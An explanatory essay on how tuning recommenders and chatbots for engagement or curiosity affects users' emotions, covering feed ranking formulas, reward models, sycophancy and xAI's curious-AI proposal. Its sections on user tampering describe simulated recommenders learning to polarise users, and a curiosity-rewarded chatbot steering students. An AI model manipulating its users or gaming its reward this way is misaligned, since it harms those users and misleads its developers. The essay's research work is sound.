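# Optimising an AI for engagement or curiosity, and the unintended emotional effects on its users

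## How an optimisation target can affect a user's emotions

Companies tune social media feeds and chatbots to increase an optimisation target, which is a measurable quantity such as clicks, time spent or user ratings. In most feeds and some chatbots, the target is a form of engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicking, replying, watching, sending another message or coming back the next day. Tuning a system to increase activity can also change how its users feel, even though the target does not include feelings.

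In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a weighted sum of the likes, reactions, comments and reshares it expected from each user, hoping to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and the media. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the change had the opposite of its intended effect, and posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach.

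### The recommender loop

Facebook's feed is a recommender system, software that chooses and orders existing items for each user. Such systems begin with a pool of content, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) explains, and most of them share a similar design. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the path of a post through it. When a user opens the main feed, the software gathers some 1,700 candidates, from accounts that the user follows and from strangers. It drops posts that are too old or that the user has already seen. For each of the rest, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, and the software combines the predictions into one score:

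score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X scores each post using predictions of how a user will respond to it, and posts with higher scores go nearer the top of the feed, after some adjustments for variety. The notes to its May 2026 code release list the predicted actions, which include likes, replies, reposts, clicks, video views and time spent on a post (X, 2026). Blocking or muting the author and reporting the post carry negative weights, so the designers did allow for dislike. But a user who is upset by a post and doesn't block, mute or report does nothing to lower its score.

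The ranking depends heavily on the weights, and X does not publish the ones it uses. In documentation from 2023, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Counting only likes and replies, A scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.47, and B scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.86. B ranks first whether the replies are thanks or insults. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a user who replies to an item out of anger.

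The model predicts engagement from past behaviour, roughly by estimating how similar users engaged with similar posts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. The predictions are poor for one person at one moment but much better in aggregate.

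The platform records what the user does with the feed and returns that data to the model. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop from behaviour to data, to algorithm, to exposure, and back to behaviour. Small early differences can grow in such a loop, because an item near the top attracts activity that keeps it there. The paper is a theoretical argument, but it draws on MusicLab, an experiment in which participants evaluated unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, popularity varied widely between identical set-ups, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success. MusicLab had no personalisation and did not measure mood, so it supports the part of the argument about feedback but does not test the part about emotion.

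Platforms have larger goals than activity, such as advertising revenue and users who are glad they visited, but they can't measure progress towards those goals quickly enough to choose which post to show next. They can quickly measure engagement with every post, so they use it as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about.

Engineers usually decide whether to keep a change to the system by running an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the old or new version, record the same measures for both groups over a fixed period, and compare the averages. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains that random assignment balances everything else that might differ between the groups, so only the change or chance can explain a difference in the results. The test therefore gives strong evidence of cause, but only for the measures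 the engineers chose to record. For example, a week-long test that counts only clicks can show that a new ranking raises clicks, but not how it affects users' mood, which the engineers could measure by adding a questionnaire.

### Tuning a chatbot from ratings

A chatbot has no pool of posts to rank. Its developers start from a language model that can already produce fluent text, and then adjust which replies it tends to give. In the usual method, which Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, outline, raters compare candidate replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply. A common formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a rater would prefer reply A to reply B:

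P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The chatbot then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

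Developers choose what a reward model measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mixture of signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Meta has tuned a chatbot directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Another model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the team used its predictions to help pick replies for the chatbot to learn from. Seven-day A/B tests then compared new versions with the current one. Of the eight versions tested after the public launch, seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters,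 and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much the active users did.

On conversations from real users, the reward model ranked the remaining version's replies above the previous version's about 71% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. In the A/B test, however, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that scored well with the reward model but did not hold people's attention. Meta was using the reward model as a proxy for engagement, and engagement as a proxy for whatever users get out of a conversation.

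The main difference between a recommender and a chatbot is that a recommender selects existing items, such as infuriating posts, while a chatbot writes new text for one person. When a user has just disclosed a quarrel or a bad night, the chatbot can respond with a flattering or alarming sentence that nobody has written before. Training can shift the warmth and wording of every reply, and normally only one person reads each one.

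A recommender also affects what people write, though more slowly and through their own choices, because people who post for an audience adapt to what its ranking rewards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay notes that American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. The technologies are also converging. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors that the company is merging language models with the recommender systems behind its feeds and advertising.

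### Two meanings of curiosity

Some people propose curiosity as an alternative to engagement, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is an AI's own drive to learn. Developers could train a system with a "curiosity reward" for learning something new, such as a fact about its user. "Drive" here describes the training and implies nothing about what the system experiences.

Existing feeds do something similar on a smaller scale, which engineers call exploration. Alongside videos the user will probably like, the system shows some of an unfamiliar kind to find out whether they appeal. TikTok does this notably often. However, exploration in a feed usually still serves engagement, because the platform uses what it learns about the user to predict engagement better.

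Curiosity can also mean the user's own curiosity, which a system or a writer can use to hold attention. A headline that promises a secret and withholds it creates a curiosity gap, which is the distance a person feels between what they know and what the headline hints at. Clicking closes the gap, or seems to. Until 2012, YouTube optimised its recommendations for click rate, and misleading thumbnails became ubiquitous. It then switched to expected watch time. Advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus may have a similar origin. So few people click on any advertisement that an image counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks, and the system doesn't record the disgust of the others.

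Optimising a chatbot for curiosity and optimising it for engagement can produce the same visible behaviour. A chatbot may end its reply by asking what happened next because training rewarded it for learning about the user, because questions make people write back, or for both reasons.

### What counts as an emotional effect

A claim that a system affects emotions can refer to the words people write, the feelings they report in the moment, or their lasting wellbeing. Words are the easiest to collect, because software can count positive and negative terms in millions of posts. Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment relied on such counts, but they reflect feelings only partly. In one of the studies in *The dynamics of emotions in online interaction*, participants' reports of how pleasant they felt after writing a post helped to predict whether it contained positive or negative language. *Validating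 daily social media macroscopes of emotions* reports low to moderate correlations between the sentiment of people's posts and their answers to emotion questionnaires. People adjust what they write for their audience, and the counts omit anyone who doesn't post.

The tone of a chatbot's replies is an even less direct measure of the user's mood. Across Meta's 15 versions, the proportion of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. That figure describes only the model's language, so users could have felt better, worse or the same.

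Asking people how they feel comes closer to measuring wellbeing, but it captures only how they feel at that moment. Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run. An athlete may suffer through a training session and be glad of it, and someone may enjoy an evening of scrolling and snacks while knowing it does them no good. A chatbot that comforts a user tonight could leave them better or worse off in a month, and a rating collected tonight cannot show which.

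Researchers need to state how large a change is for any of these outcomes. Suppose two groups of users rate their mood from 0 to 100. The group with the old feed averages 60 and the group with the new feed averages 59. In both groups the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individuals spread around the average, is 20 points. The effect size known as Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the SD, which here is 1/20, or 0.05 SD. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although *Recalibrating expectations about effect size* notes that Jacob Cohen, who proposed these benchmarks, admitted choosing them arbitrarily.

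An average effect of 0.05 SD may be negligible for most individuals but still matter across a large number of users. If mood scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and an SD of 20, and every user loses one point, the proportion who score below 20 rises from about 2.3% to about 2.6%. On a platform with 100 million users, that is about 280,000 more people in a very low mood. The same average could also arise if 95% of users felt no change and the other 5% lost 20 points each. Five million people would then be much worse off, which the average alone would not show.

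Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, discuss the bulletproof vest as an example of a small average effect that hides a large effect on a few people. Vests make a large difference to people who get shot, but barely change the average across the millions who never do. They caution that psychologists seldom study groups in which most people have nothing to gain from a treatment, so a small average effect in psychology may simply be small, and anyone who claims that it matters at scale needs to provide evidence. An experiment on a platform's general population seems closer to the vest example, because most of the users may not be vulnerable. This is a reason to look for an affected minority, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

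Small emotional effects may also change over time. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives gradual accumulation as one reason to take small effects seriously, and cites baseball, where a batter's skill explains very little of any single attempt but shows clearly over a season. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, reply that this example in effect predicts a batting average from itself, so it is the most favourable case possible. Most psychological outcomes have other stable causes, people get used to things, and an effect may shrink as easily as grow. A one-point drop in mood this week could become a ten-point drop in a year or disappear, and researchers have to follow users for the year to find out.

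### What "unintended" means

An emotional effect is unintended when the optimisation target does not include it. Lerman calls the mismatch between such targets and human welfare "functional, not intended" because the system works as designed but uses signals that diverge from what people value. For example, Facebook's 2018 formula included comments and reshares, which led it to favour posts that provoked outrage.

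An unintended effect may still be foreseeable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too eager to please. The company described the emotional side of that behaviour as unintended, yet its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Once a company has measured a harmful effect, leaving the target unchanged is a choice, even though the target does not mention emotion. A single product can have both intended and unintended effects. If a developer rewards warm replies because warmth keeps people talking, the warmth is intended, but if some users come to depend on it, that dependence is unintended.

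## Two views of what engagement measures

Critics of engagement targets hold that a system tuned for activity can learn to exploit emotion even if nobody wants it to. Defenders hold that people mostly spend time on what serves them, so engagement is an imperfect but reasonable measure of value. Both sides accept that platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, but they disagree about what a click, a reply or a return visit shows.

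### The case against engagement targets

According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a machine's fixed goal will always differ from its designers' goals, because they cannot list everything people care about and weight it all correctly. A feed tuned for clicks accounts for very little of what people care about. If anger produces clicks and the target does not penalise anger, the system will favour posts that make people angry, regardless of what its designers intended.

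The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group co-founded by former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, puts more weight on commercial incentives. Its *Social Media in Society* says that companies want to keep users on the site for as long as possible, so they release "features that capitalize on the human brain's vulnerabilities". Harris calls the competition "a race to the bottom of the brain stem", and the group now makes a similar complaint about manipulative chatbots. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that studies platform design, notes that companies often judge staff performance partly by engagement, so an engineer can earn credit for raising time spent whether or not users are better off.

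A ranker can favour a distressing post without any representation of distress. Suppose a feed has one free slot and two candidate posts. Post A is a video of strangers shouting at each other on a plane, and post B is a guide to fixing a dripping tap. The platform shows each post to 1,000 people, and a day later it asks those who clicked whether they are glad they did.

| | Post A (shouting match) | Post B (tap repair) |
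|---|---|---|
| People who click | 120 | 80 |
| Glad a day later | 30 | 60 |
| Not glad a day later | 90 | 20 |

A ranker that maximises clicks shows post A because its click rate is 12%, against 8% for the alternative. For every 1,000 views, the platform gains 40 clicks, but 30 fewer people are glad they saw the post. An A/B test that recorded only clicks would show a 50% improvement. Training the model on the new clicks then moves more shouting matches to the top of the feed.

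These numbers are invented, and others would give a better result. If 150 people had clicked on the tap repair, the same ranker would have shown it, and both clicks and satisfaction would have been higher. Critics and defenders disagree about how often real posts resemble those in the table.

### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the problem would remain even if a platform wanted only to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

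Their mathematical model divides each user into a reflective self, which decides whether to open the platform, and an impulsive self, which can keep the session going. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
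- *p* is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. The paper calls this "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts. After it has had enough, the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) posts, which bring the reflective self no value and cost it the time. The expected length and value of a session are therefore:

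posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose a wanted post is worth 2, an unwanted post is worth 0, and the time either takes is worth 1. Each wanted post then brings a net gain of 1, and each unwanted post a net loss of 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content.

| Content | p | q | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
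| Nothing hooks the impulsive self | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Half the posts hook it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Three-quarters hook it | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Five-sixths hook it | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing hooks it, but interest lasts longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gains 10 and the other gains nothing. A platform that observes only session length cannot tell these users apart. If the platform makes posts any more moreish than in the fourth row, a visit becomes worse than staying away, and the reflective self stops visiting. The platform would see engagement rise steadily, then drop to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

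Moreish content is not always bad in this model, because posts that hook people may also be more enjoyable. If the value of a post rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, with *q* still at 0.8, the user does best when *p* is about 0.55, with a session of about six posts worth 6.5 in total. But engagement keeps rising until *p* reaches about 0.9, where the user views more than 14 posts and gains nothing. A platform that raised *p* to increase engagement would therefore help the user up to about 0.55 and harm them beyond that.

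Engagement can also be a poor measure of value even when users are not acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's attention for an hour when one short video would have solved their problem. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best available result if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

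The model shows that more use can mean less value, but it contains no data on how often that happens. It leaves out emotion. Anger or anxiety could make a post moreish, but so could suspense or a good joke. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. A defender of engagement metrics might dispute this, since someone who enjoys an idle evening has gained something.

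*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a similar split with chatbots. Over four weeks, people in its trials came to find a relationship-seeking chatbot less engaging, while their attachment to it grew.

### Selecting posts and changing users

In the example of the two posts, the ranker finds a reaction that people already have. Russell's more alarming claim, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is that a system can raise its click rate by changing people to make them easier to predict. He suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, in which case making users more extreme would raise the click rate.

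Whether a system has such a reason depends on how far ahead its reward extends. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts that agree with their politics and 10% of posts that oppose them. Suppose also that two opposing posts would annoy the user enough to raise the click rate on agreeable posts to 60%. Over ten posts, a system has two options:

- Ten agreeable posts produce 10 × 0.4 = 4 clicks.
- Two opposing posts followed by eight agreeable ones produce 2 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.6 = 5 clicks.

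A system rewarded only for the next click always shows the agreeable post, which yields 0.4 clicks against 0.1 for the annoying one. The later benefit of annoying the user does not count towards that choice. If the system is instead rewarded for clicks over all ten posts, it does better by annoying the user first, which yields 5 clicks rather than 4. Over only three posts, the same plan would yield 0.8 clicks rather than 1.2, so the incentive appears only when the horizon is long enough to make up for the early loss.

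Engineers can build long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to increase its total reward over many steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating its user's opinions to increase later engagement. A recommender has an incentive to do this if its recommendations can affect the user's opinions and doing so raises its expected reward. It acts on this incentive, which they call exploiting user tampering, if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions.

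They tested this with a simulated recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They programmed the simulated users so that seeing posts from the opposing side made them more likely to click on posts from their own. After training on five types of user, the system treated left-wing users in three stages. For about the first quarter of the session it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. It then switched mainly to right-wing posts, although these got few clicks. For the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not try to polarise centrists, whom it could not influence.

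This shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover the strategy without anyone describing it. But a much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks, collected similar rewards. Polarising users therefore gained the system little, even in a simulation designed to allow it. Real people's opinions are harder to shift, so a system could easily gain less from polarising them than from better predicting their existing tastes.

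In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared long-horizon and short-horizon systems. The preferences of their simulated users changed over time, and users with certain preferences made more predictable choices. The long-horizon system drove users strongly towards one such set of preferences and earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-horizon system. The researchers then scored the chosen items by the preferences users had at the start. On that measure the short-horizon system scored 1.99 and the long-horizon system scored −0.08, which means that users of the long-horizon system gained nothing from their choices as judged by their original tastes.

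The short-horizon system also shifted preferences, though much less. A system can therefore change people without any incentive to do so, because what they see affects them. Engineers could also introduce a longer horizon by keeping whichever version of a ranker raises activity over a month. They may then select one that changes users, even though each version optimises only for the next click.

The evidence that recommenders learn to change their users to increase engagement comes from simulations such as these. Carroll and colleagues designed their set-up to reveal the incentive, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly abstracted. Both studies modelled tastes or political opinions, not mood. The incentive is less hypothetical, since both papers cite work at large platforms on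 reinforcement learning for recommendations. Evidence about real users is harder to interpret. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, describe the evidence for those three supposed effects of recommenders as mixed, partly because researchers define them differently.

### The case that engagement reflects value

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Defenders of engagement targets give more weight to behaviour because it involves giving something up. An hour on a platform is an hour the user could have spent elsewhere, whereas a user gives up nothing by ticking a box to ask for more serious news. *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014) quotes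 a 2014 interview in which Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, described the feed in these terms, saying that the company provided technology that "helps people get what they want".

The best evidence for this view is user retention. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that when companies compare engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, users of the ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the platform and are substantially more likely to remain users in the long run. If ranking mainly exploited people, we would expect some to notice and leave. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, though critical of engagement targets, accepts that chronological feeds can make the experience worse.

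A return visit is also better evidence of value than a long session, even in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. In that model, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but the reflective self decides whether to begin one, so a user who returns expects to gain something. That gain may be small, since users who gain 5, 4 or 2 in the table above all come back. If people open an app out of habit, without deciding to, a return visit is even weaker evidence.

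Facebook's worries lend some support to the idea that unpleasant products lose users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported an experiment in which the company hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 to see whether what those people posted would change. After a public outcry, Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the experiment, explained that the company had wanted to examine the common belief that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. He said the company was also concerned that "exposure to friends' negativity might lead people to avoid visiting Facebook". If that fear was correct, a company that wants its users to return has a reason to limit how bad its feed makes them feel.

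That protection works only against feelings that drive people away, and anger or anxiety might bring some people back to check for replies. Kramer's explanation also shows that Facebook was interested in emotion partly because it affected visits. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *All the world's a laboratory*, point out that the published paper described the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. They consider this consistent with the company's aim of making its product more engaging.

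The psychologist Tal Yarkoni defended the experiment in two blog posts, the second titled *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* (2014). He argued that the measured effects were tiny, comparable to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average. He also doubted that the experiment had changed anyone's feelings. Someone who logs on to write about a wonderful day at the beach may decide not to post after seeing that an acquaintance's father has died. That person is being tactful and isn't necessarily sadder, but software that counts positive words would record fewer of them, as it would if the person were sadder.

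Yarkoni also rejected the idea that Facebook had interfered with a natural feed. A full list of friends' activity would overwhelm people and a random sample would bore them, so someone has to choose what every feed shows. Friends, parents and employers also try to influence people constantly. He argued that what matters is whether the influence serves the person's interests, and he thought the product would probably be less pleasant without experiments. This defence is narrow, because small effects from one week of hiding posts reveal little about years of ranking by engagement, and Yarkoni said explicitly that he took no position on whether companies improve their users' lives.

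He later withdrew his claim that most people knew companies constantly experiment on them, because the reaction convinced him that many did not. This weakens the argument from revealed preference, because a choice is poor evidence of approval if the person doesn't know what they are choosing.

Behaviour can also mislead when people change it to influence what they will see later. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes an experiment in which people did this. A listener might, for example, skip a song they like to avoid getting too many similar ones, and a system that treats the skip as dislike would be wrong. The experiment also suggests that users are less passive than critics sometimes assume.

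Defenders can reply that surveys have problems too. People may report the tastes they think they ought to have, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Answers may also depend on when people are asked. Someone who enjoyed a video at midnight may disapprove of it at breakfast, and it isn't obvious which answer should count. Kleinberg and colleagues add that surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, and that the answers may be noisy. They suggest using surveys to find out when to trust engagement. In their model, for instance, if users say they want to see five posts but see eight, the extra three are due to moreishness. If satisfaction rises with use, the platform can trust its behavioural data more.

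People who work on these systems seem to accept parts of both arguments. In *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a Tech Policy Press interview about a paper that company employees helped write, the speaker says engagement ranking improves retention but in many cases trades off against quality.

### Where the two views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether an enjoyable evening that someone later regrets was good for them. Most of it depends on questions that researchers can investigate:

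- Do the posts that earn the most engagement stir more emotion than other posts, and do users want to see them when asked? Critics expect a wide gap between what people click on and what they endorse, and defenders expect a narrow one.
- Does changing a feed alter how people feel, or only what they write? If feelings hardly move even after months, most of the concern about emotional harm falls away.
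- Do people return because they benefit or because they have formed a habit? Researchers could compare the time people want to spend with the time they do spend, and ask whether those who stop are glad.
- Do the systems that companies actually use change people in ways that make later engagement easier to obtain? The simulations show that a recommender can learn to do this, but a demonstration in a real product would need to show that the system's recommendations changed its users and that it made them because of the later reward.
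- Do the answers differ for chatbots? Evidence that feeds have small effects may not apply to them.

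## The proposal to build a curious AI

Elon Musk proposed building a curious AI in July 2023, when he introduced his new company xAI in a live audio talk on Twitter. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He was considering whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would let humanity survive. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes his reasoning that such an AI would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and probably more interesting than the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

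Musk also saw curiosity as a way around the political problem of deciding whose morality to program into an AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sympathised with that worry, but he argued in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that the plan would fail, and that the outcome would be worse if it succeeded.

### Scientists and fruit flies

Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also move on once it had learned enough, just as scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and then returned to less pleasant experiments.

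Alexander also objects that developers can reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, but can't be sure which goal it has learned. An AI that explores ruins and icy moons may be trying to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. He would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could then tell it to try being curious, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people.

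Musk gave his best reply in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pointed out that humans are curious about the universe but don't try to spread chimpanzees through it. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set aside protected zones for them. He added that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a tiny increase in the number of its robots, which would all be much the same, and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

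This is a reasonable answer on extinction, because it weighs a small gain against an irreplaceable loss. It is much weaker on how the AI would treat the people it kept. People protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, but a curious AI might not care about anyone. Musk accepted that his predictions were "only probabilities". He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, to expand human consciousness, a value that curiosity does not supply.

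A chatbot with a curiosity reward would have the same gap on a smaller scale. It would be rewarded for learning about the user, but the reward would not depend on the user's mood. It may learn much more from someone in the middle of a divorce than from someone describing an ordinary Tuesday. Whether it would comfort the person going through the divorce, question them or upset them further depends on how its developers measure curiosity.

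### Curiosity as a training signal

One approach has an AI predict what it will observe next and rewards it in proportion to its prediction error. In a maze, this encourages exploration because a room the system has never entered is hard to predict. As the room becomes familiar, the errors and the reward shrink, so the system gets more reward by going elsewhere.

The method breaks down when something stays unpredictable forever. If one room contains a television showing random static, the system can keep earning rewards by watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Alexander similarly argued that if curiosity means seeking complexity, a superintelligence might eventually replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex.

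Rewarding learning progress avoids much of this, because the system is then rewarded only when its errors shrink. Suppose it has to give the probability that the next toss of a fair coin will be heads, and its error is the square of the difference between that probability and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Its best strategy is to answer 0.5 every time, which gives an error of 0.25 per toss. Over 1,000 tosses, a prediction-error reward would total 250, while a learning-progress reward would total zero because the error never falls. If the tosses followed a hidden pattern that the system could work out, the learning-progress reward would total 0.25 as the error fell to zero, and then stop. In practice, the system has to estimate its progress from limited data, so it can count a run of luck as progress.

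A chatbot rewarded for prediction error would get more reward from an erratic user than a steady one, and would also be rewarded for making a steady user erratic. If it were rewarded for learning progress instead, a user's emotional outbursts would bring reward only while the chatbot was getting better at predicting them. These are inferences from the reward formulas, not experimental results.

### Rewarding a chatbot for learning about its user

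Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, built a version of this for conversation. Training from ratings tends to produce replies that suit the average rater, and many methods of personalising them need a long record of the user. The researchers wanted a chatbot that could find out what a new user was like during the conversation. They gave it a user model, which assigns a probability to each type of person the user might be, and rewarded it when that model improved:

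curiosity reward for a turn = probability of the user's true type after the turn − probability of the true type before it

They added this to the usual reward for a good conversation. In their education setting, the chatbot taught students who differed in how they liked to learn. In their fitness setting, it recommended exercise to people with different characteristics. The users in both settings were simulated, so the researchers knew each user's true type and could calculate the reward exactly.

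Suppose a student may prefer either practical activities or stories, and in fact prefers activities. The teacher's user model starts at 50% for each. The table shows five turns of the conversation and compares the reward with an alternative equal to the probability the model assigns to the true type at each turn.

| Turn | Probability of "prefers activities" | Reward for improvement | Reward for current accuracy |
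|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.85 | +0.25 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 4.05 |

The improvement rewards add up to 0.40, which is the final probability minus the initial one. The total always equals this difference because each turn's "after" is the next turn's "before", so the intermediate values cancel. Wan and colleagues don't write out the sum, but it follows from their definition. If the conversation continues for ten more turns with the probability unchanged at 0.90, the improvement total stays at 0.40, while the current-accuracy total rises to 13.05.

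The paper's results agree with this arithmetic. Teachers had longer conversations when trained on current accuracy, but not when trained on improvement. Both rewards sound like "get to know the student", but the one for current accuracy acted in part like a reward for conversation length.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the user model is. With two equally likely types, entropy is 1 bit, and it falls to 0.47 bits when the model is 90% sure of one of them. The reward is 0.53 bits whether or not that type is correct, whereas the improvement reward would be +0.40 if it is correct and −0.40 if it is wrong. Training on entropy led the teacher to steer the student. A teacher can become more certain by finding out which learning style a student prefers or by pushing the student towards one. The simulated recommenders of Kasirzadeh and Evans and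 of Carroll and colleagues also changed their users, but they were rewarded for clicks rather than for certainty about the user.

Overall, the method adapted conversations to different learning styles and generalised better than conventional training, without reducing conversation quality. The evidence on fitness is more limited. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, reports fitness results only for an agent that followed a script, so these results do not show that training taught a chatbot to ask better questions. The NeurIPS conference version reports significantly better personalisation in a conversational recommendation task.

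### Incentives to prolong and to provoke

Because the improvement rewards cancel, the curiosity term doesn't reward a chatbot for continuing to talk once it has learned what it can. Its total can't exceed 1 minus the starting probability, or 0.50 in the example. If the developers discount later rewards slightly, as is common, the chatbot gets more reward for learning quickly than for learning slowly. Musk's kind of curiosity has no such limit, since there is always more of the universe to understand.

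The ceiling depends on having a fixed list of things to learn. With 20 yes-or-no facts about a user, each starting at 50%, the maximum reward is 10 points instead of 0.50, and collecting it takes more questions. Moods complicate the ceiling further because they change. Suppose a companion chatbot raises its probability for the user's true mood from 0.50 to 0.90 every evening but is back to guessing by the next. If each evening is scored separately, the total reward over 30 evenings is 30 × 0.40 = 12. If the developers instead keep one running total and subtract 0.40 for each of the 29 overnight losses, the total is 0.40. Only separate scoring makes return visits valuable, and even then the chatbot would have an incentive to encourage them only if its training counted rewards across visits. Wan and colleagues studied single conversations, so this too is reasoning from the formula.

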